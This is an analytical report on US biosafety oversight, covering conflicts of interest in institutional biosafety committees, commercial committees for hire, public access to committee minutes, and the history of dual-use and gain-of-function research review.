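About three-quarters of the chairs surveyed would have kept outside members even if NIH had stopped requiring them. This is encouraging, although a chair might keep outsiders because they improve the review or because they never cause trouble. The survey recorded only the chairs' opinions, and the outsiders might have described their influence differently.

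An earlier assessment was less favourable. According to Encyclopedia.com, Dutton and Hochheimer (1982) accused some committees of meeting too rarely or too informally to do their job, in *Institutional biosafety committees and public participation*, published in *Nature*. This particularly affects outside members, who are unlikely to hear about a project through casual conversation at the institution. If the chair approves it alone, as many chairs told GAO they sometimes did, outside members have no say.

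A doctoral study at the University of Baltimore, *Institutional biosafety committees and the public stewardship of bioscience research* (2014), looked at the ratio of outside to inside members. Outsiders tended to make up a larger share of stand-alone committees than of those serving a whole university system, and a larger share in places without a local biosafety ordinance. The second result is surprising, since one would expect more public involvement in a city that passes its own rules. Perhaps institutions in those cities have larger committees, where two outsiders make up a smaller share. NIH requires two outsiders whether a committee has five members or fifteen, so insiders can always outvote them on a committee that appoints only the minimum.

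In 2022 Undark found that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. Companies had approached David Gillum, a former president of ABSA International, to sit on committees as a community member. Zach Adelman, who had chaired Virginia Tech's committee, doubted that any committee achieved the public participation NIH had in mind.

Expert outsiders are better than lay members at finding mistakes, but they are probably less likely to question whether their own profession's habits are acceptable to the neighbours. The community member at Columbia who asked how a laboratory would keep the SARS and MERS coronaviruses apart had a background in clinical research, and someone without it might not have thought of the question. Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers free training to residents joining a committee, which should help those without a scientific background. But willing residents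 can be hard to find. When a group left flyers on cars near MIT with false warnings of bioweapons research, Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, met two of the people responsible and invited them to serve on a committee, and both declined.

### What the recusal rule covers

The NIH Guidelines bar a committee member from reviewing or approving any project in which the member "has been or expects to be engaged" or "has a direct financial interest", as NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* words it. The member may still give the committee information. NIH recommends, but does not require, that institutions also write a formal conflict-of-interest policy.

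The conflict-of-interest rule covers a member's own stake in a project. An immunologist on the committee who submits a protocol can answer questions about it but cannot vote on it. She can still vote on a protocol from her department head, a close friend, or a competitor for the same grant.

A committee member employed by a university can vote on a project that would bring the university a great deal of money, provided that she has no direct financial interest in the project. A recusal rule that prevented this would be hard to write, because every employee has some interest in the university's success. Excluding all employees would leave only the outside members, and a committee may have just two.

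Some institutions go further than NIH. Minutes from the University of Washington (2025) record a reminder to members that conflicts of interest include sharing a grant with the researcher or being related to them. NIH's draft biosafety policy, published in August 2026 and open for comment until October 19, would broaden the rule for everyone by excluding members with a direct financial conflict or "any other conflict of interest" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft doesn't define that phrase, so each institution would have to decide whether it covers friendship, rivalry or a pending promotion.

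The draft would also let a committee count recused members towards its quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Suppose a committee of five has a quorum of three. If only three members attend and one is recused, the other two could decide.

### Colleagues who judge colleagues

Adelman was still seeking tenure, a permanent post that requires approval from senior peers, when he criticised senior colleagues' protocols at Virginia Tech. The recusal rule did not prevent him from reviewing their projects. Criticising them took some courage, and we don't know how many members in his position elsewhere have kept quiet.

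NIH notes that many institutions count committee service towards promotion and tenure. This makes it easier to recruit members, who give up research time for a job that can make them unpopular. But it doesn't protect a member whose promotion depends on a researcher who resents the committee's decision. An institution could avoid much of this problem by appointing only tenured members, or by sending a senior colleague's protocol to an outside reviewer, as Adelman did with unfamiliar work.

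Reviewers may also hesitate to demand expensive precautions from a colleague who may later review their own projects. In GAO's survey, 55 percent of public-sector chairs and 32 percent of company chairs were running recombinant DNA projects. On the other hand, someone who runs such experiments knows where they go wrong. GAO asked about both the chairs' research and the changes committees required, but it did not publish a comparison showing whether committees chaired by active researchers required fewer changes.

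Researchers often attend the discussion of their own work, which NIH encourages because they can answer questions. At companies, 71 percent of chairs said that researchers attended all or most of the time, compared with 20 percent in the public sector. Criticising a plan is harder in front of its author. But company committees more often demanded stricter containment than the Guidelines specified, so the researchers' presence can't have silenced them completely.

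### The institution's own stake

A university gains grants, publications and prestige from its researchers' experiments, and it also controls the committee that reviews those experiments. NIH recommends that a senior official appoint the members and that senior administrators assess the committee's performance. This can help a committee, since researchers are more likely to accept a decision that the university's leaders support. But the members then answer to people who have to worry about the university's income. Employees who review their own company's AI training runs are in a similar position.

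This conflict is clearest when the committee and the institution's leaders disagree. In 1987, Gary Strobel injected elm trees at Montana State University with a modified bacterium before his committee had reviewed the experiment. He held the university's only endowed chair for research. The committee called for strict sanctions, but the university's president issued a personal reprimand, one day after Strobel had destroyed the trees. The committee's chair told GAO that he was disappointed with the sanctions.

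The president may have been protecting a valuable researcher. He may also have thought a reprimand was enough because the experiment carried little risk and Strobel had removed the trees. The case shows that a committee can press for tougher action against a prominent colleague than its university is willing to take. Better recusal rules for the committee's members would have made no difference here.

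### Committees for hire

A hospital that wants to test a gene therapy may need a biosafety committee even if nobody there knows much about biosafety. Since about 2016, companies have offered to run one for a fee. By early 2022, three of them together maintained more than 1,000 committees, according to Undark.

Advarra contracted a core group of experts to serve on hundreds of committees. It filled the community seats from a network of people in every major American city who were available at short notice, and it aimed to review a proposal within six business days. Another company, Clinical Biosafety Services, grew from one client in 2017 to more than 500 committees by November 2021. Its founder, Chris Jenkins, said that clients paid around $6,000 a year and that the members it recruited made about $150 a meeting.

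Kavanagh (2022), a scientific adviser at the commercial provider WCG, reported that more than 2,700 committees were registered with NIH in August 2022. The total had roughly doubled since 2019, and the three companies probably ran over a third of the committees. Kavanagh also reported that many universities hired a company to review their clinical trials but kept their own committee for laboratory research. Advarra says it represents hundreds of clinical and basic science research sites across North America. In *What Is an IBC?*, WCG tells potential clients that centrally run committees can meet whenever needed, whereas university committees often meet monthly.

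WCG also calls a biosafety committee "independent". A hired committee is more independent than a university's in one respect, because its experts don't work alongside the researchers or depend on them for promotion. It may also be more consistent, since the same people review similar trials at hundreds of sites. But the company wants to keep its clients, and critics told Undark that a firm known for often saying no could lose business.

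Daniel Eisenman, who runs Advarra's biosafety services, replied that "compensation is not affected based on the committee decision." He added that any rubber-stamping would hurt Advarra's reputation and reduce the value of its reviews. His first point answers the charge that a reviewer earns more by approving a protocol, but not the critics' concern that a dissatisfied client can go to another firm the following year. His second point depends on clients valuing careful work, as a hospital that fears an accident will. A hospital that mainly wants its trial to start on time may not.

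One client out of 500, paying $6,000 a year, hardly matters to a company like Jenkins's. Trial sponsors could have more influence. Kavanagh says they often pay the full cost of commercial review, and a drug company that tests a product at forty hospitals could take forty contracts elsewhere.

The fast reviews are less worrying than they sound, because clinical trials generally need only BSL-1 or BSL-2, the two lowest containment levels. Researchers should also be able to test the critics' suspicion. When a trial runs at several hospitals, some may use a commercial committee and others their own, so researchers could compare the containment levels and changes each committee required for the same product.

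Gillum worried instead that hired committees might not "truly represent the institution and the community", although he believed they met NIH's requirements. NIH's draft policy would make this easier to check by requiring institutions to tell NIH whether an outside firm administers their committee and to keep a current list of members on their websites. Anyone could then find an expert who sits on hundreds of committees, but they could not tell from names alone that a "community member" is a virologist.

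The draft could also shrink the market for commercial committees. Committees must currently approve all the gene-transfer trials that the Guidelines cover. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), they would have to approve only trials of products that can shed, replicate or integrate into a patient's DNA, trials with riskier procedures, and trials that give people microbes from Risk Group 2 or above. Many mRNA vaccine trials, which contributed to the boom in commercial committees, would probably no longer need committee approval.

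### NIH as funder and overseer

NIH funds the research it oversees, so when a committee fails, it must decide how severely to penalize an institution whose work it chose to support. Its strongest penalty is to withdraw funding, which would also end work that NIH wanted done. A Cambridge councilmember objected to this conflict of interest in 1976, before the system started, and some biosafety professionals share the objection. Gillum told Undark that many in biosafety would agree that NIH perhaps "shouldn't be self-policing". NIH also has its own laboratories, and its draft policy would apply to them.

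Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, disagreed. She said NIH's mission is to fund research responsibly, which includes oversight. NIH also knows the science, and few universities can risk ignoring the agency. These are good reasons to involve NIH in oversight, but it still has an interest in the outcome. Tucker herself cited NIH's role as a funder as the reason it does not audit committees.

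The draft biosafety policy leaves NIH in both roles. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a separate federal policy of July 2026 adds review by an independent third-party body for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, a much narrower category.

### Whether the conflict weakens review

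Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, thinks the conflict of interest is built into the system. He says the government has delegated "full responsibility" for evaluating and improving research protocols to the institution that will carry them out. He told Undark that lax oversight is the expected, and even the intended, result of a programme that is "voluntary, not monitored, and not enforced." He would replace the Guidelines with laws or regulations, and have an independent federal agency other than NIH monitor and enforce them.

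Calling the committees "voluntary" goes too far, because an institution that accepts NIH money for this research must have one. His other two points are stronger, since a conflict of interest does the most damage when nobody is checking.

The main reply, from the biosafety consultant Barbara Johnson, is that an institution harms itself if it tolerates a weak committee. "There's just too many places where that can lead to trouble," she told Undark. An infected employee, a public scandal or a suspended grant would do an institution far more harm than a careful review. GAO's survey partly supports her. Half of the registered companies had containment rules stricter than NIH's, compared with a fifth of public-sector institutions. Two-thirds of the companies monitored the health of staff who worked with recombinant DNA, compared with 30 percent of public-sector institutions. These companies were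 apparently protecting themselves, but most had volunteered for oversight and were probably more careful than the rest of the field.

Johnson's argument holds only if weak review leads to trouble often enough for an institution to care. Most experiments are low-risk, so a careless committee can go for years without an accident. Fear of trouble did not make Montana State set up its committee promptly or stop the rubber-stamping at Virginia Tech. It should have more effect at a laboratory that handles lethal viruses, where everyone understands what an escape would mean. But even there, the institution would suffer only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so an administrator who considered only the institution's losses would spend too little on preventing one.

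Ebright's view also has a difficulty, because the Rutgers committee, which he says functions well, has the same built-in conflict as every other university's committee. Good review is therefore possible despite the conflict, and an institution's leadership and the people it appoints must also matter. The conflict probably makes weak review more common, and the incentives Johnson describes probably limit the damage at some institutions, but there is no good measure of either effect.

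Researchers could measure the conflict by giving the same protocols to the home institution's committee and to a committee elsewhere that doesn't know whose they are. If home committees consistently required fewer precautions, especially for projects with large grants, Ebright would be right that the institution's stake distorts review. If they required as many or more, the conflict would matter less than he thinks. To test Johnson's reply, researchers could check whether institutions that NIH has corrected lost grants, staff or students afterwards. If they lost nothing, other institutions have little reason to fear being corrected.

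Boston requires a second approval for BSL-3 and BSL-4 research, so researchers could gather evidence without a new experiment by counting how often the city's committee found a serious hazard that the institution's own committee had missed.

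## Public access to committee records

A committee's conflict of interest would matter less if outsiders could see how it reached its decisions. The NIH Guidelines give the public a right to a committee's minutes, but until 2025 people had to ask for them, and many institutions were slow to reply or had no minutes to send.

### What institutions had to disclose

Under the Guidelines, an institution must give the minutes of every committee meeting to anyone who asks. It must also supply any documents exchanged with its funders that the funders would have to release, such as the list of committee members and their short biographies. The Guidelines encourage institutions to let the public attend meetings where privacy and commercial interests allow.

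The Guidelines do not specify how detailed the minutes should be. Patterson (2004) gave NIH's answer in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings*, a memo to committee members and staff. The minutes should cover the main points of discussion and "the committee's rationale for particular decisions", but they don't have to be a transcript. Institutions may black out trade secrets, members' home addresses and details that would directly compromise security, as long as they do so consistently. The minutes are open to "the public", which includes any person or organisation, anywhere. Institutions may charge for copies, but not so much that it discourages requests, and they generally shouldn't make people travel to the campus to read the minutes.

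Patterson, who ran NIH's Office of Biotechnology Activities, wrote that the office had recently received a number of queries about minutes. Many of these queries were probably about faxes that one man had sent.

### The Sunshine Project's first survey

In January 2004 Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a bioweapons watchdog group, started asking committees across the country for the minutes of their last two meetings. *Biosafety Committees Come Under Scrutiny*, Field's 2005 article for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes biosafety officers and university lawyers debating on mailing lists whether to reply. One officer vowed to respond "when and only when directed by the NIH to do so." About 70 percent of the committees had replied by late March. On May 3 Hammond asked NIH to suspend payments to nine institutions that had not replied, and Patterson's memo followed eleven days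 later.

Accounts of the survey give different totals. Undark reports that Hammond wrote to 390 committees. *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an autumn 2004 article in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, reports 439. Hammond may have contacted more committees after the first batch of faxes, though neither account mentions this. A total of 439 would include nearly every committee in the country, since The Sunshine Project's *Sunshine Project 2006 IBC Survey* (2006) counted 444 registered with NIH two years later. A third figure, 218, covers only the colleges and universities that Hammond evaluated.

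Hammond's report, *Mandate for Failure*, found that fewer than 5 percent of committees provided an "adequate" level of public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian. The newspaper doesn't give the criteria for that rating, and Hammond was campaigning for tighter control of this research.

Field reports that 82 percent of public universities replied and two-thirds produced minutes showing that the committee reviewed research protocols. Of private universities, 79 percent replied and 57 percent produced such minutes. Only 45 percent of biotechnology companies replied. If these percentages apply to the 218 colleges and universities, more than 120 of them could show some review, yet Hammond rated at most 21 of the 439 committees adequate. He must have wanted more than proof that a committee was working. In his report, he complained, for example, that University of California campuses had blacked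 out text in a "heavy-handed and inconsistent" way, and that some of their minutes referred to other documents so often that readers could not tell what the committee had done.

### What missing minutes meant

Hammond told Undark that the committees without minutes "weren't functioning," which was true of some. His written testimony to Congress, *Proliferation of Laboratories Handling Biological Weapons Agents* (Hammond, 2007), describes the first meeting of Utah State University's committee, which the university called after he asked for the committee's minutes. The members received a list of projects that their committee had supposedly approved over the previous six and a half years, before it existed. Mount Sinai in New York first told him that its minutes were available only on a "need to know basis," and later that it had none because its committee did not meet.

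Other committees had reviewed research without meeting. Rockefeller University told the *Chronicle* that its committee had reviewed 161 protocols between January 2000 and July 2004, but it had only one set of minutes from those years. The Medical College of Wisconsin had reviewed 222 protocols in a similar period and could document them only with approval letters. Tulane University's committee had worked by telephone and e-mail. Outsiders could not check whether these reviews had been careful. Rockefeller argued that its electronic records, including the members' votes, were exempt from disclosure.

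Even the records that institutions produced were not always genuine. A biosafety officer at the University of Hawaii at Manoa sent Hammond minutes of two meetings and later admitted to writing them from memory for his benefit. AlphaVax, a vaccine company, told a researcher in a memo that its committee had "met and reviewed" an amendment on July 12, 2006. According to Hammond, the company conceded that the committee had not met since May 2003.

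NIH treated most of these failures as misunderstandings of broadly written rules. It told the *Chronicle* that it was investigating every complaint, but by the time of the article it had not acted against any university. NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder* warned institutions that compliance was mandatory and announced site visits for the coming year. Hammond wanted NIH to cut off funding, but NIH's guidance had some effect on its own. Tulane and Rockefeller said that their committees began meeting in person after NIH issued it.

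Pressure on companies, by contrast, led more committees to withdraw from NIH's register than to release minutes. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to give him minutes. By the following September, 8 had provided at least some, while 17 had withdrawn from the register and provided none. Most companies had registered voluntarily, so they were free to leave. An AI developer that publishes its internal reviews voluntarily could stop just as easily.

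### Whether minutes show what a committee did

For his second survey, in 2006, Hammond asked every registered committee for three years of minutes. He then picked 100 institutions with laboratories at BSL-3 or above and searched federal databases for grants that seemed to require that level of containment. If the committees were doing their job and recording it, their minutes should have shown a review of each funded project.

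| Grants that appeared in the committee's minutes | Institutions |
| --- | --- |
| All | 2 |
| Most | 11 |
| Fewer than half | 28 |
| None | 27 |
| The databases listed no such grants | 32 |

Hammond told Congress that he could verify full local oversight in only 2 percent of cases. This figure overstates the problem because it includes 32 institutions that had no relevant grants to oversee. Of the other 68, 2 (3 percent) had minutes covering every grant, and 27 (40 percent) had minutes covering none.

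Even with these corrected figures, we cannot tell how much research went unreviewed. Only 27 percent of the 100 institutions routinely named the organisms in their minutes, and only 12 percent described the hosts and carriers used. If the minutes record only that the committee approved protocol 112, nobody can match that entry to a grant for plague research. Also, a third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA work, so some projects with unmodified pathogens would never have reached them.

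Minutes that record a date, a project title and a vote show that a review took place. To judge whether the committee decided well, an outsider also needs to know which organism the laboratory would use, what the researchers would do to it, what containment they proposed, and what the committee changed and why.

Sometimes the minutes contained enough detail for an outsider to find a possible breach of the Guidelines. Hammond reports that in 2005 and 2006 researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison handled complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus at BSL-3, with their committee's approval. By his reading, the Guidelines required BSL-4, because nobody had permanently disabled the copies' ability to produce live virus. NIH was funding the research and had not noticed. Hammond, who had no access to the laboratory, says he found the problem by analysing committee minutes. Minutes that gave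 only a project number and a vote would not have revealed it.

### Undark's requests in 2021

In mid-October 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for recent minutes and permission to attend a meeting. Its e-mail to the Albert Einstein College of Medicine bounced because the committee's public address accepted messages only from insiders and approved senders. SUNY Downstate did not reply. After six weeks and repeated reminders, none of the eight had sent minutes.

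Columbia, New York Medical College, NYU Langone and Rockefeller eventually sent minutes and invited the reporter to a meeting. Weill Cornell Medicine took nearly five months to have its minutes ready to mail. NYU Langone's meeting was entirely virtual, but the hospital required the reporter to travel to a conference room in Manhattan to watch it, with a press officer, a biosafety administrator and a member of the legal office present. The hospital said it would ask the same of any member of the public.

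Eight institutions in one city are a small sample, and Georgia State, Vanderbilt and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill replied faster. But the eight included well-known research institutions, and the disclosure duty was decades old. New York Medical College (2021) adopted a procedure for handling such requests on December 16, two months after Undark's request, and the document lists no policy that it replaced. Some of the delay may therefore have come from staff who had never answered one. Someone with less time than a reporter would probably have given up.

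### Minutes posted since June 2025

NIH now expects institutions to post the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 1, 2025 on their own websites, as soon as the committee has approved them and staff have made any permitted redactions (*Implementation Update*, 2025). NIH also publishes the name and role of every committee member. Older minutes are still available only on request. *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) meeting minutes*, a collection by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, contains minutes obtained through freedom of information requests, including 244 pages from the University of Texas Medical Branch at Galveston added in July 2025.

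In December 2025 NIH started requiring committees to include the web address of their minutes in their registration, which exposed a problem with commercially run committees. In *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website*, Doyle (2026) told clients of the commercial provider WCG that NIH did not accept the company's practice of posting their minutes on its own site. Each client would have to publish the minutes itself, which Doyle expected many to find challenging. Commercial firms run a large share of all committees, so many institutions may have spent the first months of the new rule out of compliance without knowing it.

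There seems to be no published count of institutions that now comply, and no systematic study of what the posted minutes contain. Rockefeller University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* page lists four sets of minutes from July 2025 to January 2026. In 2004, the university could produce only one set for a period of four and a half years. Columbia University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) are also online. The University of Louisiana at Lafayette has a page for minutes but states that its committee has approved none since June 1, 2025, without saying whether the committee has met.

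The posted minutes differ a lot in how much they reveal. Nova Southeastern University (2025) recorded the renewal of a project on the toxicity of an inhaled "antioxidant/anti-pathogen agent". The entry gives the title, the approval and a vote of five to none, and under "discussion" it notes only that one member had not yet arrived. UMBC listed the members at its July 2025 meeting but removed the name of a person who had come to raise concerns about training records.

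VA Greater Los Angeles Healthcare System's *IBC Minutes* (2026) include more of the committee's reasoning, in this case about how long its approvals should last. Some members thought yearly applications were pointless because the content rarely changed, while others worried about losing track of high-risk studies. They settled on three years for most projects and one year for those that need screening for possible misuse. Because the minutes are public, readers can see that they record nine votes in favour and ten abstentions, although only nine voting members were present. The second figure is presumably a typing error.

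The minutes of Main Line Health (2026), a hospital system near Philadelphia, describe a committee losing patience with an investigator. Members objected to the tone of the investigator's replies and to repeated rounds of review without progress. They decided not to look at the protocols again until the investigator had made every requested revision. They also proposed bringing in virology experts and asked a senior official to intervene. This record is much better evidence of real scrutiny than a unanimous vote, but it also lets anyone read about one employee's difficulties at work.

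NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 would require institutions to use a standard template for minutes, which should at least make committees easier to compare. Few people may be reading the minutes so far. Undark found that the public rarely attended meetings, and Rosalind Franklin University (2025) recorded that nobody had asked to attend its September meeting.

### How much secrecy committees need

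Biosafety professionals give several reasons for keeping some records private. A laboratory's location could help a thief or an attacker, and a description of an unpublished experiment could help a competitor. Activists oppose some recombinant DNA research, and virologists have faced threats and harassment since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she favoured transparency as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or the safety of individual researchers. She added that some institutions "would prefer just no one to know what they're doing."

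Hammond responded to the security argument by drawing on his experience with more than 1,000 requests for records. He thought institutions could nearly always address security concerns by removing room numbers and details of security systems, which many of the records didn't contain anyway. Hammond was not neutral, but Patterson's memo similarly allowed institutions to remove sensitive details and required them to release the rest.

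Boston University is good evidence that he was right. It runs a BSL-4 laboratory where scientists study Ebola, and it was posting all its committee's minutes before NIH required anyone to. The university had promised full transparency after residents fought the laboratory's construction. "We have no secrets," Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance there, told Undark. If a university with one of the country's most dangerous collections of pathogens can publish its minutes, a college that works mostly at BSL-1 can't easily claim that security prevents it from doing the same.

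Trade secrets are a stronger reason to withhold minutes, because a company may not want rivals to know which product it is developing. But Hammond found that 2 of the 20 largest American biotechnology companies, Genzyme and Millennium, released theirs. Both were based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a local ordinance makes the NIH Guidelines compulsory. The companies evidently stayed in business after releasing their minutes, although the minutes may have revealed little.

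The risk of harassment comes mainly from naming researchers. An institution can replace names with numbers, as the Medical College of Georgia did after Hammond's first survey, and still describe the organism and the containment. This works less well at a small institution, where the topic alone may identify the researcher.

Publication could also make the minutes less useful. Members who know that colleagues and journalists will read their criticisms may voice fewer of them, or the person taking notes may leave them out. Main Line Health's minutes show that this doesn't always happen. To find out how common it is, researchers could request a committee's minutes from before June 2025 and check whether they are more detailed than those it has posted since.

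Openness also puts institutions at a disadvantage. Hammond gave Congress a list of laboratory accidents, including a researcher in New Mexico jabbed with a needle carrying anthrax and workers in North Carolina exposed to tuberculosis when a fan failed. He took them mostly from committee minutes and acknowledged that the list was therefore skewed towards institutions that had been more open about their accidents. As long as disclosure is voluntary or poorly enforced, the most candid institutions will look the most dangerous, which gives the others a reason to record less.

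## Review of dual-use experiments before they are done

A committee's minutes can show how a laboratory planned to contain a virus, but they rarely show whether anyone asked if scientists should make it at all. NIH leaves that question to separate procedures for dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results, products or methods could also do serious harm. The US government developed these procedures between 2004 and 2024, often in response to experiments that were already finished.

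Dual-use review is harder than containment review because the danger may lie in the knowledge an experiment produces. Safety staff can repair a cabinet or retrain a technician, but neither helps once a method for making a virus more harmful has been published. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations unexpectedly produced a mousepox virus that could overcome vaccination. Mousepox does not infect people, so the virus posed little danger to the laboratory's staff or neighbours, and a committee that looked only at containment would have had no reason to object. But the work raised fears that terrorists could alter smallpox in a similar way, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

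Timing is another difficulty. A committee can tighten containment halfway through a project, but nobody can withdraw a result that people have read. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, asked life scientists how burdensome it would be to address the risk of releasing dangerous information. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer rose from 2.4 at the design stage to 2.6 during data collection and 3.3 during writing and publication. Acting is easiest before the experiment, when people know least about what it will find. AI developers have the same problem with a training run.

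Reviewers must also weigh the danger against the benefits, and experts disagree about the benefits even in hindsight. GAO interviewed eight experts about gain-of-function research of concern, which it defined as work that changes a microbe's traits in ways that could increase illness or death in people. Seven said this research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the eight split evenly over whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Seven could not name any accident or outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, while the eighth was convinced that it had caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

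### Who flags, who reviews and who can refuse

Each version of the policy gave these jobs to different people.

| Policy | Who flags a project | Who reviews it | Who can refuse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 proposal | The researcher or the biosafety committee | The biosafety committee, with NIH's advisory committee for hard cases | The committee or NIH |
| 2012 policy | The funding agency | The funding agency, with the institution | The funding agency |
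| 2014 policy | The researcher | The institutional review entity; the funding agency checks the plan to reduce risk | The institution or the funding agency |
| 2017 framework | The funding agency | A group in the health department, which only advises | The funding agency |
| 2024 policy | The researcher, then the institution | The institution and the funding agency, plus the department for the most dangerous work | The institution or the funding agency |

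In 2004, the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The report named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. It proposed building on the existing review system for recombinant DNA, with biosafety committees being the first to review these experiments. The government did not adopt this plan, but it did create the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which helped establish the label "dual use research of concern" (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025, *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*).

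### The bird flu papers

In 2011 American funders had no rule that required anyone to flag a dual-use experiment before it began. That year two teams with NIH funding submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed an estimated 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours.

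The NSABB reviewed the papers after the experiments were over. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts, it supported full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers came out that year.

Supporters of the work thought knowing the mutations would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would use the papers as instructions. By the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, the viruses already existed and its only real choice was how much to publish, so it could do little about either fear. A funder that had raised the issue at the proposal stage could have asked for a safer experiment. Nobody had required the researchers to classify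 the work, so they had not hidden or misclassified anything.

### A list of agents and experiments

In the same week that the NSABB changed its mind, the government issued its first dual-use policy. The policy required federal agencies to review the research they funded for projects that combined any of 15 listed agents and toxins with any of seven types of experiment.

The 2014 policy moved the first step to the laboratory. A researcher who works with a listed agent must tell the institutional review entity, a local body that may be the biosafety committee or part of it. The entity decides whether the project involves one of the seven types of experiment and, if so, whether it is dual-use research of concern, meaning work that one can "reasonably" anticipate will yield something that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. If it is, the institution writes a plan to reduce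 the risk, which the funding agency must approve. NIH officials told GAO that NIH would not fund a proposal that the institution's committee or review entity had not approved.

All 15 agents on the list are also select agents, so an institution can usually check a researcher's answer against the laboratory's federal registration. Later policies partly gave up this advantage, because deciding whether an experiment could reasonably yield something dangerous requires judgment and cannot be checked against a register.

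But the list, which included H5N1, left out the viruses in two later controversies, SARS-CoV-2 and mpox. The government could not easily fix this by regulating more viruses as select agents. Officials told GAO that adding SARS-CoV-2 to the select agent list would have burdened the clinics that were testing and treating patients (*Public Health Preparedness*, 2023). By law, the government can waive the requirements for only 60 days in an emergency.

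### Departmental review and how rarely it happened

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The pause followed the H5N1 dispute and several unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, according to *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which analyses policy for Congress. NIH identified 21 projects that the pause covered. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of NIH most involved with dangerous pathogens, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. The Congressional Research Service could not establish with certainty which projects stopped.

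A new framework from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, replaced the pause in 2017. It covers enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, which are pathogens that someone has made more transmissible or virulent and that are likely to spread widely and cause serious disease. It excludes viruses as they occur in nature, however dangerous, as well as surveillance and some activities connected with making vaccines.

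At NIAID, a programme officer first looks for proposals that may qualify, and a committee then decides whether to refer them to HHS. The HHS review group asks several questions, including whether the pathogen could credibly cause a future pandemic, whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory can do the work safely. These questions suit a dual-use experiment better than a biosafety committee's questions about containment. But the group can consider only the proposals a funding agency sends it, and the agency can ignore its advice.

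By September 2022 the group had reviewed three proposals, all from NIAID. Two were bird flu projects that NIH first funded in 2013 and that the 2014 pause interrupted. The group reviewed them in 2018, and NIH let them continue. The third was also on influenza. The group judged it acceptable with extra precautions, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

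By July 2025 the total had reached four, according to the department's website. Three of the projects had been changed to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. The Congressional Research Service found that HHS was the only federal department that had set up such a review or reported funding research of this kind.

Four projects in more than seven years is very few. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents covered by dual-use policy. Most of these probably had no prospect of producing an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so we can't infer from them how many projects NIAID should have referred. The 21 projects from 2014 aren't a good benchmark either, because the pause used a different definition.

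The count may also miss some of the framework's effect. When NIAID's committee thinks a proposal needs departmental review, it can let the researchers remove or change the risky part instead. Researchers facing months of extra review have good reason to do so. HHS has not published how many projects researchers withdrew after agencies referred them, so a safer experiment that replaced a dangerous one may not appear in the figures.

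There is better evidence that the referral rule was unclear. Agencies had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, but the framework did not specify how likely that outcome had to be. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". Officials at HHS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed that it was open to interpretation. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIAID had told its staff in its own written guidance to refer a project if in doubt. GAO asked HHS in 2023 to set a standard, but HHS had not done so by December 2025.

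Outsiders also could not check the group's judgment. HHS did not publish the group members' qualifications or explain how they applied the criteria, and GAO could not assess whether they had the right expertise. Officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. That is a good reason to withhold names, but HHS could still list the members' fields and describe how they reach a decision.

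### Boston University's coronavirus

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a virus that combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with the rest of an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. The virus uses the spike to enter cells. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the infected mice in one experiment, while Omicron killed none. Within days, news outlets reported that a laboratory had made a deadlier virus.

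The university said that its biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. But Emily Erbelding, a senior NIAID official, told the health news site STAT that the team's grant applications had not described this experiment, and that its progress reports had not made clear that the work might enhance a pathogen. She said NIAID would have wanted to discuss it beforehand.

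Boston University replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID. It said it had paid for the experiments itself and had used the federal grants only to develop tools and methods. It also denied making the virus more dangerous, noting that the early strain had killed all the mice in the same experiment.

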